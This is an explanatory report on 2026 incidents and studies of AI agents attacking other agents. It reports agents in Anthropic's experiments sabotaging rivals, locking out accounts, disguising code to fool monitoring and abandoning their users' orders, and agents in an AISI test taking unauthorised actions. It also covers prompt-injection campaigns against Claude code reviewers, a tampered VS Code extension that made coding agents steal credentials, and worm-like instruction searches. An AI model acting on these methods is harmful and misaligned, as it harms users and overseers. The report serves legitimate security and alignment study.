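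On 28 February, hackerbot-claw opened a pull request that replaced 109 lines of the file. In the new text, it asked the reviewer to add a note to the project's front page, save that change to the project and post a comment approving the pull request. Sharma describes the tone as friendly and casual. The pull request also included a trivial edit to a script, apparently to make the submission look like a normal contribution. The account then asked Claude in a comment for a thorough review, to start a second pipeline.

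The reviewer, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, recognised the manipulation and opened its review with a warning to the maintainers. Cohen (2026) reports that this took 82 seconds in *Hackerbot-Claw*, a report for the AI security company Pillar Security. Twelve minutes later, the account tried again with a pull request that presented its demands as the project's normal review policy. The reviewer refused again, in a review that took 89 seconds, used 14 tool calls and cost $0.39.

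The agent's task probably helped it. A reviewer compares the files before and after a change, so the agent could see that a stranger had replaced the documentation with instructions. An agent that receives only the finished file can't make that comparison. The log of the second review shows that the agent had also noticed the file came from the pull request it was reviewing.

The pipeline also restricted the agent to four GitHub commands, none of which could edit files or save changes, so it could not have carried out two of the three demands. But one of the commands posts comments, so the agent could still have published the false approval if it had been deceived.

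Hackerbot-claw had made two similar attempts the day before, which Sharma does not mention. Hamsen and colleagues report that it posted a bug report and a feature request, 14 minutes apart, in Datadog's main project, where a Claude agent reads each new post and assigns it to a team. Hackerbot-claw told the agent in one post to put a label on every open post, and in the other to add hackerbot-claw to the file that lists who is responsible for the code. It also asked for a short story about itself in both. The agent ignored the demands both times.

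These texts referred to particular rules in the agent's instructions, so whoever or whatever wrote them knew how the pipeline worked. But the account named in the second text did not exist, so adding it would have given the attacker no permissions.

Hackerbot-claw gave up on each agent after two attempts. Four refusals are weak evidence of how a fifth attempt would go, since an attack that works half the time will still fail four times in a row one time in 16. Hamsen and colleagues quote Anthropic's estimates that an attacker with 100 tries has a 21.7% chance of at least one success against Claude Opus 4.6 and a 40.7% chance against Sonnet 4.5. Against the smaller Haiku 4.5, ten tries give a 58.4% chance.

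### Who attacked Trivy

The worst damage was at Trivy, a widely used program from Aqua Security that scans software for known flaws. Somebody stole a powerful access token, made the project private, deleted years of releases and published a tampered Trivy extension for the code editor VS Code. Sharma and Cohen attribute all of this to hackerbot-claw. Cohen says it happened within 45 minutes on the morning of 28 February.

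The maintainers' records give a different order of events. *Trivy wiped out after a supply chain attack by an AI bot*, a personal blog post on blog.stephane-robert.info, relays a timeline that Trivy's lead maintainer put together from GitHub's audit logs. Somebody was already using the stolen token at noon on 27 February, about 15 hours before hackerbot-claw opened its pull request, and the releases disappeared on 1 March.

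BoostSecurity's *MegaGame10418* identifies another account, MegaGame10418, as the likely thief of the credentials. That account attacked the same pipeline just after midnight on 27 February, using a known method of copying secrets from a computer's memory, and had tried a similar attack on a test project a month earlier. The maintainer thought the same attacker probably controlled both accounts. BoostSecurity's *20 Days Later* adds that somebody used the stolen credentials to create branches at Trivy with the same emoji name that hackerbot-claw used.

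Hackerbot-claw's code ran in Trivy's pipeline, according to the logs Sharma examined. But the theft that made the damage possible probably came earlier, and a person with a script could have carried it out.

The tampered extension was itself an attack on AI agents. When a developer opened a project, it tried to start five coding agents, including Claude, Codex and Gemini, with their permission checks turned off. It then gave them instructions, presented as part of a legal investigation, to collect passwords and keys and send them out. A second version instructed the agents to put the results in a project under the developer's own account. Nobody has found a public project with the name specified in that version, and Cohen reports no confirmed victims.

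Cohen believes this was the first attack to spread through tampered software and use coding agents to steal data. But it is weak evidence of an AI attacking another AI. The extension delivered a fixed instruction and did not adapt to the agents' responses, and its first version came out before hackerbot-claw opened its pull request at Trivy.

### Differences between the accounts

The security companies disagree about even the basic facts.

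| | Sharma (StepSecurity) | Hamsen and colleagues (Datadog) | Cohen (Pillar Security) | BoostSecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | 21 February to 2 March | 27 February to 2 March | 20 to 28 February, about 37 active hours | 27 to 28 February |
| Pull requests | 12 or more | 16 | 14 | No total |
| Repositories (projects) | 7 | 9, in six organisations | 6 | 8 |
| Where the attacker's code ran | 4, 5 or 6, in different passages | Confirmed at Datadog | 3 confirmed, 2 unconfirmed | Trivy the most serious |
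| Description of the attacker | Autonomous bot | AI agent | "Autonomous or semi-autonomous" | Someone using the agent OpenClaw |

Part of the disagreement comes from what each company counted. Sharma's dates include the period before the first attack on 27 February, when the account was still setting up its profile. Cohen's dates end on 28 February and leave out RustPython, which Sharma dates to 2 March. Datadog probably has the most complete totals for the account's activity, because it had access to GitHub's log of everything the account did.

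The "37 active hours" appear to be the length of the whole campaign, including long gaps, rather than continuous work. The first and last times BoostSecurity lists are 37 hours and 20 minutes apart.

Sharma called the Datadog break-in likely and Cohen called it unconfirmed, but Datadog's statement confirms that the attacker's command ran. That makes four confirmed cases: awesome-go, akri, Trivy and Datadog. At Microsoft, the evidence is an unexplained delay of more than two and a half minutes in a step that should take milliseconds. At RustPython, the pipeline started to run the hidden command, but an encoding error stopped it.

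### Evidence that the attacker was autonomous

Much of the evidence that the attack was autonomous comes from the attacker. The account's profile claimed that it worked from an index of 47 kinds of pipeline flaw and found, tested and exploited them by itself. SC Media's *AI bot facilitates sweeping GitHub repository compromise* repeats a claim that the account had scanned nearly 47,391 projects. BoostSecurity says the attacker used OpenClaw, the harness behind most of Moltbook's agents, but does not explain how it knows.

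The independent evidence is mostly about speed. Cohen found that the first change to one copy of a project came 11 seconds after the copy was created, and that a series of test attacks each lasted less than a minute. The pull requests also carried structured session numbers. This shows that software operated the account, but not that a language model made decisions, because a script with prepared attacks would be just as fast. Cohen attributes the 11 seconds to changes prepared in advance.

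The way the attacks varied is better evidence of a language model. The account matched its technique to each project's flaw, kept revising the attack on awesome-go until it worked, and reworded its instructions to the Claude reviewer within 12 minutes. A simple script could not have done all that, but a skilled person could have, especially with a chatbot to help write the attacks.

Cohen also found signs that a person was involved. The software that updated the account's profile page had 69 recorded runs. Ten were started manually, in four working sessions at times that would suit someone in the Americas. But an agent with access to the account could also have started those ten runs. Cohen thought the two posts in Datadog's main project were decoys and counted them as evidence of human judgment. Datadog's description of the posts weakens that argument, since both were real attempts to manipulate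 an agent.

Cohen writes in the summary that the agent highly likely operated autonomously, but concludes in the detailed assessment that a human operator used a language model "as an execution layer". Upwind's *hackerbot-claw Operation Review* similarly calls the campaign a "fully autonomous exploitation engine" but also "likely the work of a pentester", a professional security tester.

Both companies' descriptions make more sense if the five decisions are considered separately. A person probably set the goal and may have picked some or all of the targets. Software got access by opening the pull requests, and a language model probably wrote and revised many of the attacks. Nobody outside the operation knows who decided what to do with the stolen tokens.

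Settling the question would require the attacker's records, including the prompts, the model's replies and a log of which actions a person approved. If the account used Claude, Anthropic should have had a record of the requests, but none of these reports uses it.

Investigators had such records in another case. BGR's *Amateur Hacker Used Claude And OpenAI Agents To Hack 14 Companies* describes a man who used Claude and Codex to break into servers and get data from at least 14 companies. He copied his Claude setup onto servers he had taken over. The owner of one of those servers contacted the research group OALABS, which led to the exposure of the attacker's full prompt history.

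He got past most of Claude's refusals by claiming to belong to a red team. His prompts were short, vague and full of typing errors, while Claude supplied the code, so the history makes it much easier to tell his part from the agent's than any timing analysis could. OALABS thinks another AI may have written some of the prompts, though. The victims were ordinary companies, not AI systems. Investigators also had detailed records of the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, which a later section covers.

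### CodeWall's agent and McKinsey's Lilli

On 28 February, the day of the ambient-code attempts, another agent got into Lilli, the AI assistant that the consulting firm McKinsey built for its staff. The details come from *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform* by CodeWall, which sells automated attack testing. The Decoder's *An AI agent hacked McKinsey's internal AI platform in two hours* reports the same sequence of events.

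CodeWall says that its agent worked without a login or human help. The agent found public documentation for more than 200 endpoints, the addresses where Lilli's software accepts requests, and 22 did not require a login. One of the 22 saved users' searches and inserted the names of the data fields directly into a database command, which made SQL injection possible. The agent sent 15 test requests, learning more from each error message, until real data came back. Within two hours it could read and change the whole database, which CodeWall says contained 46.5 million chat messages.

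The attack followed the basic loop, using error messages as feedback, but it broke into the software around the model. Rajat Rai, a security director at the sports company Dream11, said in comments published by The Stack that it "wasn't an AI vulnerability at its core". He was more worried about Lilli's system prompts, which were in the same database. Anyone who could rewrite them could change how Lilli answered every employee without tricking the model. CodeWall says an attacker could have done this, but that its own access was limited to what it needed to verify the flaws.

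CodeWall also claims that the agent suggested McKinsey as a target, citing the firm's public policy on reporting security flaws and recent updates to Lilli. People at CodeWall then decided to use the agent against the firm. If the claim is accurate, the agent helped choose its target, whereas people chose the targets for GPT-Red and the 2026 jailbreak attackers. But CodeWall doesn't give the instructions that led to the suggestion. If someone asked the agent for large companies that welcome security reports, it had much less to decide.

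According to CodeWall's timeline, McKinsey's security chief acknowledged the report on 2 March, and the company closed the unprotected endpoints the same day.

### How common attacks on deployed agents are

In *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, Nakibly and Babo (2026) searched 142.7 million GitHub posts and comments from August 2025 to September 2026 for text that an agent would read but the site does not display to people. They found 43 attacks on other people's agents, or about one in 3.3 million items. In 24 of them, the text addressed a specific agent that the project used, and nine attacks named that agent's real tools or output fields. The most common goal was to steal passwords and tokens.

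These figures do not separate attacks written by an AI from those written by people. The median age of the accounts that still existed was 2.8 years, whereas hackerbot-claw's account was one week old when it started. The true number of attacks is likely to be higher, because the search covered only part of GitHub before June 2026 and looked only for hidden text in posts. It could not find the altered instruction file at ambient-code, for example. Neither of the projects where hackerbot-claw targeted an agent is on the list.

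*Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (2026) examined 13,392 pipelines that use AI agents and confirmed 496 exploitable flaws, about one for every 27 pipelines. Whether an attack works depends heavily on the model. Nakibly and Babo replayed the 43 attacks offline against five models, and one small, fast model carried out 19% of them.

None of the attacks worked once the researchers had removed the hidden comments from the text. Removing them would be an easy defence, but some projects rely on hidden comments to coordinate their own agents. Two thirds of the hidden text for agents that Nakibly and Babo found in posts and comments came from such projects.

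## Claude agents that sabotaged each other without being told to

In an experiment published on 13 August 2026, Anthropic gave three Claude agents the same routine programming job, but with incompatible details. The agents began to shut down each other's programs and lock each other out of a shared machine, although Anthropic's instructions did not tell them to attack anything. In the hackerbot-claw case, by contrast, nobody outside the operation knows what instructions the agent had.

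### Three migrations of one backend

*Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), a post by Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, describes this experiment and several others. In each run, or episode, three copies of the same Claude model worked in Claude Code, each on its own virtual machine, a computer simulated in software. A fourth virtual machine ran a backend, the part of an application that users don't see, written in Python. The researchers told one agent to migrate this backend to Rust, another to Go and the third to TypeScript, without telling them about each other. They watched for four hours and ran 120 episodes with each model.

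Suppose the Rust agent finishes first and deploys its version, and the Go agent, following its own instructions, later replaces it. When the Rust agent finds its work gone, it could conclude that another agent has different instructions or that someone is trying to stop it. According to Anthropic, every model tested quickly assumed that the others were obstructing it on purpose.

### From lost work to disabled accounts

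The agents then sabotaged their rivals while protecting their own work. They disabled each other's user accounts, wrote programs that kept finding and stopping rivals' programs, and installed malicious code disguised as another agent's. One Opus 4.6 agent planned to pass off its Rust version as the TypeScript one so that the TypeScript agent's monitoring would leave it alone.

Anthropic describes the agents' tools as "increasingly aggressive, self-replicating malware" but does not explain how the code copied itself or how far it got. The phrase could mean a program that restores itself after a rival deletes it or, much more seriously, one that spreads from computer to computer. Either would be program code, unlike the self-spreading text in the next section.

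Some agents weighed the harm in their reasoning. A Mythos Preview agent noted that it had root (full administrator rights) and could take away the other two accounts' access. It called this "Very aggressive, potentially harmful to real colleagues", but thought the alternative might be an endless series of replacements that left the system unusable. The agent apparently thought the accounts might belong to people, so similar reasoning could lead an agent to lock out a human programmer as well as another AI.

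Agents can also harm each other without attacking. In a different experiment, Anthropic asked agents to manage queues of jobs on a system with limited capacity and gave them no way to coordinate. Each agent was only trying to get its own jobs through, but together they flooded the system with requests. In one run, it received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs. The agents' behavior in the migration experiment counts as an attack because they made stopping a rival a separate goal.

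### How the conflicts ended

Anthropic sorted the episodes by four outcomes:

- force, when an agent ended the conflict by locking others out
- passivity, when all but one agent refused to take further part
- truce, when all three agreed on a way to end the conflict
- unsettled, when none of these happened.

Most episodes with the older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, ended by force or never settled, with dozens unsettled for each model. Most episodes with Opus 4.8, Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 settled within two hours. With Mythos 5, 98% of the 120 episodes ended in a truce.

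That figure describes only how the episodes ended. In some episodes with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, one agent won by locking the others out, then reversed the lockout and made peace. Anthropic writes that these models often did this before resolving the conflict productively. Such an episode counts as a truce, but it would count as a success for the attacker in tests that measure successful attacks, such as those of GPT-Red or PIMiner. Anthropic does not give the share of episodes in which a lockout occurred at any point, and for Mythos 5 it could be far above 2%. That share matters to the owner of a shared machine because a lockout can do damage before anyone reverses it.

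In many of the truces, the agents apologised in notes attached to their code changes, removed their malicious code, explained the conflict and asked for a person to intervene. An Opus 4.8 agent that had hidden a background program wrote, "I behaved badly with the cloaked daemon".

In several Mythos 5 episodes, the agents settled the conflict with a tournament, comparing how well the application performed in each language and keeping the winner. In the example Anthropic describes, the Rust agent won, and the other two gave up the migrations their users had asked for.

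The three users' orders were incompatible, so at least two users were going to be disappointed whatever the agents did. This weakens the objection in *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* (2026), a critical blog post, that two users lost what they had requested. A stronger objection is that the agents decided among themselves which user would win, when they could have stopped and asked.

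### An attack on access

The agents mainly attacked each other's accounts and running programs rather than each other's judgment, so this was not a jailbreak and mostly not a prompt injection. It most resembles an ordinary break-in, except that the agents already had administrator rights on the shared machine and so needed no stolen password or security flaw.

The same thing could happen in the shop if the owner and her business partner each gave an agent full control of the shop's computer, and she told hers to keep the mug at $30 while he told his to sell it for $20. Either agent could end the dispute by deleting the other's login. Training the other agent to resist prompt injections would not protect it, because the attack doesn't involve sending it a message. The lockouts are also weak evidence of hacking skill, since an administrator can disable an account with an ordinary command.

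The agents sometimes tried to influence each other's decisions. The disguised programs were meant to mislead a rival or its monitoring software. The Rust agent that proposed the tournament expected Rust to win, and it looked for performance measures that would seem neutral to the others. It reminded itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". The contest was real, but its rules favoured Rust, and the other agents accepted the result and abandoned their instructions. Of the published episodes, this is the closest to one agent persuading another to disobey its user.

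The researchers made one of the five decisions in an attack by arranging the access, and the agents made most of the rest. The agents decided that they had opponents, made it their goal to stop them, worked out how, and used the result to put their own versions in place. They had little choice of target, since there were only two other agents to attack. But their hostile goal grew out of a harmless one, whereas people or a benchmark supplied the hostile goal for PAIR, GPT-Red and PIMiner.

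### Anthropic's explanation and the role of training

Anthropic suspects that two things decide whether agents settle a conflict. One is whether a model considers what the other agents know and how they will react. In the episodes that ended well, the agents realized that the others had conflicting orders and were not hostile. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 repeatedly failed to realize this and kept escalating.

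Another experiment in the same post fits this explanation. Anthropic had groups of four agents choose between two options, after giving one or more of them facts that the others lacked. To succeed, an agent had to realise that it knew something the others didn't, and the others had to listen. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 17% to 36% for the other models. A single agent with all the facts was almost always right. But Mythos 5 may be more capable in general, which could explain both results.

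The other part of the explanation is autonomy. Developers want an agent to get past obstacles without asking for help, but also to stop and ask when its instructions are unclear. An agent that is too persistent may treat another agent as an obstacle. Greater ability does not solve this, and Anthropic warns that more capable models can take forceful action sooner.

Will Anderson of the Cooperative AI Foundation also blames excessive eagerness. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, he expects the problem to grow as developers use more reinforcement learning. He also thinks the obvious remedies conflict. Training agents to resist manipulation by other agents may make them hold on to their goals more stubbornly, and training them to go along with a group may lead them to join it in doing something their owners have forbidden.

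Anderson cites a case in which training did make Claude hostile to other agents. In Vending Bench Arena, a simulated competition between businesses, Claude lied, threatened rivals and formed illegal cartels. Anthropic attributed this to training in business tasks and in resisting hostile agents. It omitted that training for Opus 4.8, and the behavior disappeared. But Opus 4.8 still sabotaged its rivals in the migration experiment, so the training can't be the only cause of such behavior.

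To test its explanation, Anthropic would have to change one condition at a time, for example by telling the agents about each other, removing their administrator rights or having a person available to answer questions. Its post contains only a rough comparison, with an experiment in which groups of 10 to 80 agents spent 12 hours building a fantasy game, using a shared code repository and a discussion forum. The agents coordinated badly. In the runs with 80 agents, Sonnet 4.6 opened 876 pull requests and Opus 4.6 opened 980, but few were merged. Anthropic reports no sabotage in this experiment, which could be because the agents had a common goal or because they had a place to talk.

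### From the experiment to real deployments

Anthropic says behavior it saw in a real deployment inspired the experiment, but it does not describe the case. *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* calls the experiment closer to a stress test, because the researchers created the conflict and handed out the administrator rights. It argues that these two conditions rarely occur together in normal use. It also points out that Anthropic tested only Claude and released no paper or code, so outsiders can't easily check the results.

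The critic gives no evidence for "rarely", and nobody seems to have measured how often agents sabotage each other in practice. An estimate would require knowing how often agents with incompatible orders share a system, how often they have enough permissions to stop each other, and how often they then do so. The experiment addresses only the last of these, in a single scenario. The 98% is a measure of how conflicts ended, so it doesn't help with any of them.

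Two teams at a company could give their agents contradictory instructions for the same software. Some agents do have more rights than they need, as in the ambient-code project's pipeline. Seemant Sehgal, who runs the security company BreachLock, called conflict under such conditions "a foreseeable outcome" in TechRadar's *Why are ‘paranoid’ Claude agents launching a turf war* (2026). Most of the people quoted in the article work for companies that sell security products or services, but their usual advice, to give an agent only the rights its task requires, would have prevented the lockouts in this experiment.

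How different models would treat each other is harder to predict. Copies of one model tend to make the same choices. When 30 agents started work on an early version of the game at the same time, 18 gave their branch of the code the same name. In a conflict, copies may therefore misread each other in the same way and escalate together. But they may also find each other's apologies and proposals unusually convincing, which would make a truce easier. Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more in their behavior, because they will have different backgrounds and won't all be Claude.

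The agents also had nobody to consult during the conflict. Some asked for a person to step in, but Anthropic doesn't describe anyone answering. In an office, a programmer could settle the choice of language in a minute if the agents asked before acting. Jeremiah Fowler, a security researcher at Black Hills Information Security, told TechRadar that agents could make thousands of decisions before a security team noticed anything unusual.

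ITmedia's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」* (2026), an article on Anthropic's August risk report, describes another controlled test designed to bring out bad behavior. Claude agents shared a workspace and competed for resources and good evaluations, and Mythos 5 shut down a competing agent. In the risk report, Anthropic also raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". But Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising* (2026) says the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents, so the new rating doesn't measure how often agents sabotage each other.

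### Uninstructed attacks on the live internet

In a July 2026 test, AI agents attacked other AI systems without being asked to, this time outside the laboratory. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a hacking challenge 122 times across several models. In ten of those runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations on the internet. Thubron reports in *Anthropic AI went rogue during a cyber test* that GPT-5.6 Sol broke into a GitHub account that another AI agent had created. Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real software project, and one of its false bug reports contained a prompt injection aimed at AI coding assistants.

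Unlike the agents in the migration experiment, these agents picked targets on the open internet, where nobody had given them administrator rights. But they started with a hacking task, and AISI had switched off the safeguards against malicious cyber activity. The test is therefore weaker evidence that an agent doing ordinary work would attack another. AISI found no resulting harm, and the project's maintainer rejected the code.

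Other agents in the test cooperated. Mythos 5 left public messages offering to work with other agents, along with instructions for reusing its accounts and tools, and later agents followed those instructions. Anderson points out that OpenAI's agents also cooperated in the July break-in at Hugging Face. In both cases, one agent's success did not undo another's, whereas only one of the three migrations could survive.

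## Instructions that spread from agent to agent

An instruction like those Mythos 5 left for other agents in AISI's test can spread much further if it also gets the agents that follow it to pass it on. The attacker then has to reach only one agent directly, and infected agents pass the instruction to others.

*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic and its fellowship programme, uses the term "mind virus" for an idea or goal that spreads from agent to agent. In Morris II, a 2024 demonstration, a prompt copied itself from one AI email assistant to another. Papadopoulos and colleagues wanted to know whether agents with more freedom would adopt a text because another agent had persuaded them to, and how far the text would spread.

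### A coding team and a chain of strangers

The researchers used two settings. In one, six coding agents share a computer and work on the same software project for 30 turns. One agent is infected from the start. Its system prompt contains a belief and tells it to spread that belief, and it can only send messages. The other five take programming tasks from a queue, and they can edit files, run commands and message each other. The researchers tried four beliefs. Two were mostly harmless and concerned the welfare of whales and of AI systems. The two harmful ones were that one country should dominate the world and that AI should dominate people.

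Each of the five agents keeps a memory file. Just before the end, the harness warns them that it is about to wipe their context and gives them one more turn to write down what matters to them. A model then scores each memory file from 0 to 3. Only a 3, which means the agent clearly advocates the belief, counts as an infection. The researchers considered judging the conversations or questioning the agents afterwards, but found that these methods gave noisier results.

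A high infection rate in this setting is weak evidence that a belief can spread from agent to agent, because the first agent can usually message all the others directly. In the other setting, the chain, the text has to keep spreading without the first agent. Two agents exchange messages for ten turns each, and then the harness erases the conversation. If the second agent has become infected, it restarts with only its files and meets a new agent. One of those files, SOUL.md, describes the agent's identity and goals. The harness inserts it into the system prompt at every start, as OpenClaw does, and the agent can edit it.

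In the chain, Papadopoulos and colleagues tested the same beliefs and four actions: creating a file that advertises a cryptocurrency, secretly altering a programming tool, deleting a user's files, and running an install script from an unknown source. The judge counted an agent as infected with an action only if the agent's files contained the text in a form likely to make the agent pass it on. For a belief, the agent usually also had to express it when questioned.

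### The search for texts that spread

The researchers used a language model, Kimi K2.5, to write the texts because Claude models refused to write mind viruses. Kimi wrote a batch of candidates, and the harness tried each on a few agents. Kimi then received the best ones, usually with a record of what the agents had said and done, and wrote new variants. After about ten rounds, some texts spread reliably. The method resembles TAP's search for jailbreaks, except that it scores texts by how well they spread.

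For the file-deleting action, this search found nothing that spread on Claude Haiku 4.5. After getting past Claude Code's refusal to help, the researchers let it run the tests, read the results and revise the text, and it found a version that worked. People chose the goal and built the test, but Claude Code carried out the whole search.

The published infection rates therefore come from the texts that did best in a long selection process. The researchers also ran most of their tests on Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, the models they had used to select the texts. The search failed for some goals. For example, it never found a text that got Haiku 4.5 to both send out secrets and spread the instruction, although it had some success with Gemini.

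Many of the winning texts shared an odd style, full of talk about protocols, consciousness and resonance. The style mostly came from the models that wrote the texts. Texts about consciousness or persistence made up 99% of the successful ones, but also 96% of what Kimi wrote before any selection. When the researchers had a model remove the style, the harmful beliefs usually spread less well, though some texts without it still spread.

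### What helped and hindered the spread

How much the target model mattered depended on the belief. In the coding team, the belief in AI dominance spread among agents running on DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B and Gemini 3 Flash, but agents running on Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 resisted it completely. The harmless beliefs spread much more widely. Haiku agents that adopted the whale belief began writing software to translate whale sounds.

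Even the harmful belief rarely led to serious actions. Infected Gemini agents stopped their assigned work and often wrote files meant to preserve or spread the belief, but they probed the network around their computer in only one of 20 trials. They talked more readily about removing agents that had not joined them.

In the chain, the harmful actions did spread on Haiku 4.5, because the successful texts presented them as useful or harmless. GPT-5.4 was about as easy to infect as Haiku, so more capable models are not always safer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was immune. When the researchers put the text directly into its identity file, it deleted the text and warned the other agent. Gemini 3.1 Pro also resisted strongly. The experiments do not cover models released in the second half of 2026.

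How far the texts spread also depended on how the agents were connected. The texts had evolved in a network where every agent could message every other. In one version of the coding team, the infected agent could message only one colleague, who was the only link to the other four. Most of the texts failed at the second hop, from that colleague to the rest.

In the chain, it also made a large difference whether an infected agent kept the text in its identity file or an ordinary file.

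| Where the infected agent kept the text | Share of infected agents | Infected the next agent | Did not pass it on | Next agent did not accept it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity file | 88% | 55% | 23% | 22% |
| Other files | 12% | 17% | 68% | 14% |

When the text was in an ordinary file, the agent often started without reading it, or read it and ignored it. But the harness includes an identity file in the agent's instructions every time it starts. An owner could remove much of the risk by not letting the agent edit that file.

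The text also spread less among agents with work to do, mainly because infected agents worked on their tasks and failed to pass it on. An empty identity file made infection more likely. Telling the agents they were on a social network made infection less likely, because they treated the messages as less reliable.

Texts also changed as agents retold them. After several retellings, one that argued for American dominance had become a note that agents depend on the kind of computer they run on. It was still spreading, but it would no longer have benefited whoever released it. Texts that agents copied word for word kept their content much better.

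Changes to a text could also help it spread. In 20-hop runs, where the researchers erased everything except the identity file between hops, some altered versions survived without anyone selecting them and infected new agents more often than the originals did.

### A few sentences of warning

The most effective defence was a short paragraph in the agent's identity file. It explained that some agents carry ideas that can spread to others, and that a request to do something and pass the request on is a sign of such an idea. With this warning, none of the four actions spread in the main tests. Warned agents often also persuaded the infected agent to clean its own identity file.

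Nasr and colleagues showed with 12 published defences that a defence can look perfect until someone designs an attack against it. Papadopoulos and colleagues therefore repeated their search against Haiku agents that had the warning. They tried more than 150 texts over 15 rounds. None got past the first hop, and the best one infected a first agent about 5% of the time.

The test is fair but limited. It used one model and a search that its designers describe as far from optimal. They think a text built around a jailbreak might get an agent to ignore the warning. But the warning has a lasting advantage, at least against texts like these, because each had to contain an open request to be passed on, which is exactly what the warning tells the agent to look for.

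### Why the number of contacts matters

Suppose, as an illustration, that every hop succeeds with probability 0.55, the rate for identity files, and that each infected agent meets only one other agent. The chance of five successful hops in a row is then

0.55^5 ≈ 0.05,

or about 5%. A single chain nearly always breaks early.

The result changes if each infected agent meets several new agents. With *m* contacts and a success probability *p* for each, an infected agent infects *mp* others on average, which gives an average of (*mp*)^*n* new infections in round *n*. The outbreak tends to grow if *mp* is above 1, which means that each agent has more than 1/*p* contacts. Papadopoulos and colleagues give the same rule. The threshold is 1.8 contacts at *p* = 0.55 and almost six at the 17% success rate for ordinary files.

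| New agents that each infected agent meets | Infected by each, on average | New infections in round five, on average | Chance that the outbreak dies out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 100% |
| 2 | 1.1 | 1.6 | 67% |
| 5 | 2.75 | 157 | 2% |

The last column assumes that contacts succeed or fail independently and that there are always new agents to meet. In a real outbreak, an agent that fails to pass the text on to one contact may fail with all five, which makes the outbreak more likely to die out. Growth also slows once most of the agents an infected agent meets already have the text.

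The same arithmetic applies to defences. If each agent has five contacts, an outbreak stops growing once about 64% of agents are immune, because each infected agent then infects fewer than one other on average. So if enough agents had a reliable warning, it would also protect those without one.

It also explains how texts in the experiment could last for 20 hops when each attempt to pass them on had only about a 50% chance of success. The researchers ran 20 conversations at each hop, divided among the agents infected at the previous hop. Some of the 20 nearly always succeeded, which kept the chain going. The result shows that a text can stay infectious over 20 hops, but it doesn't show that a single line of agents would carry it that far.

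### The search of Moltbook

An agent on Moltbook could reach far more than two others, since thousands of agents could read the same post. Papadopoulos and colleagues searched a collection of Moltbook posts up to 18 March 2026 for mind viruses. They removed posts about a heavily advertised token, then filtered the remaining 700,000 or so for words and phrases typical of instructions to spread. This left about 35,000 posts, of which a model classed about 2,000, from about 400 accounts, as attempts to start something like a mind virus.

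The researchers then looked for signs that other agents had passed these texts on, such as shared links, identical runs of ten words and posts with similar meaning. In nearly every case, one account or a handful had written most of the copies. The most prominent text asked agents to post in one section of the site and to add the same request to all their future posts. Seven accounts that posted at the same steady rate produced most of its copies. A few other agents did as the text asked, which counts as one hop from agent to agent. But the copies stopped soon after the seven accounts did, so the researchers found no second hop.

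The crustacean religion came closest to an exception. One account wrote most of the posts about it, but activity continued for a little while after that account slowed down. The religion's install command replaced an agent's identity file, much as a successful mind virus would. However, other agents wrote fewer than ten posts containing the command, and some of the interest may have come from people, who also liked the religion.

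The search could have missed cases because it relied on explicit wording and had no access to the agents' files or private messages. But the result fits an experiment with a small copy of Moltbook that the researchers built. Their search method found posts that infected a first agent, but none that then infected a second. Infected agents rewrote the text in their own words, influenced by other posts they had read, and the diluted version did not persuade other agents.

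The only version that did better used ordinary malware. When an agent ran an install script, the script overwrote the identity file, so the agent no longer had to copy anything accurately. Over one hop, this worked in about 60% of attempts with Gemini 3 Flash, about 5% with GPT-5.4, and none with Haiku 4.5.

### A worm for OpenClaw agents

Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested an attack on OpenClaw itself, the harness that Papadopoulos and colleagues had imitated. They published *AgentWorm* in March 2026 under the name ClawWorm. An infected agent persuades another to add instructions to its own main configuration file, which OpenClaw loads every time it starts. The newly infected agent then carries out the attacker's command and passes the instructions to agents it meets in group chats.

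The instructions could arrive on a web page that the infected agent recommended, in an add-on from OpenClaw's public marketplace, or directly in a message. Zhang and colleagues tested each combination of these three routes, three harmful commands and five models 50 times, for a total of 2,250 trials. A trial succeeded only if the target saved the instructions, carried out the command after a restart and then passed the instructions on in reply to a routine message.

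The attack succeeded in 63% of trials. The add-on worked best, at 82%, followed by direct messages at 55% and web pages at 51%. Across models, the rate ranged from 40% for Kimi K2.5 to 84% for Minimax-M2.5. The infected agent could make up to three attempts on each target and wrote its own follow-up messages when the target hesitated. This helped a good deal, raising Kimi's rate from 22% after the first attempt to 40% overall.

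The researchers followed the worm along 90 chains for up to five hops. Chains that used the add-on averaged 4.8 hops and those that used a web page averaged 4.1, compared with 3.0 for direct messages. The add-on and web page chains went further because every agent got an identical copy of the file. In direct messages, the agents rephrased the instructions each time, so an order from a coordinator could end up as a suggestion from a colleague. Papadopoulos and colleagues found the same weakness when agents retold a text.

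Zhang and colleagues also projected how the worm would spread through 40,000 OpenClaw agents that each had five contacts per round. If all of them ran on Minimax, each infected agent would infect 5 × 0.84 = 4.2 others at first, and most of the network would be infected after seven or eight rounds. Even if owners cleaned half of the infected agents in every round, between 37% and 58% would stay infected, depending on the model.

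The projection depends on the assumption of five contacts. Each contact also represents as many as three conversations of up to eight turns each, because the success rates were measured that way, with targets that had little else to attend to. On Moltbook, by contrast, most authors never returned to their own threads. Zhang and colleagues expect slower spread and lower success rates outside the laboratory.

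### Why warnings worked less well against AgentWorm

Zhang and colleagues also tested written warnings, taken from advice that OpenClaw users had published. General advice to be careful lowered the attack's success rate from 65% to 55% on the four models in this test. The strictest warning, which told agents never to change their own configuration because of a message, web page or add-on, lowered it to 37%. At that rate, an infected agent that contacted five others would still infect 1.85 of them on average, so the worm would keep spreading.

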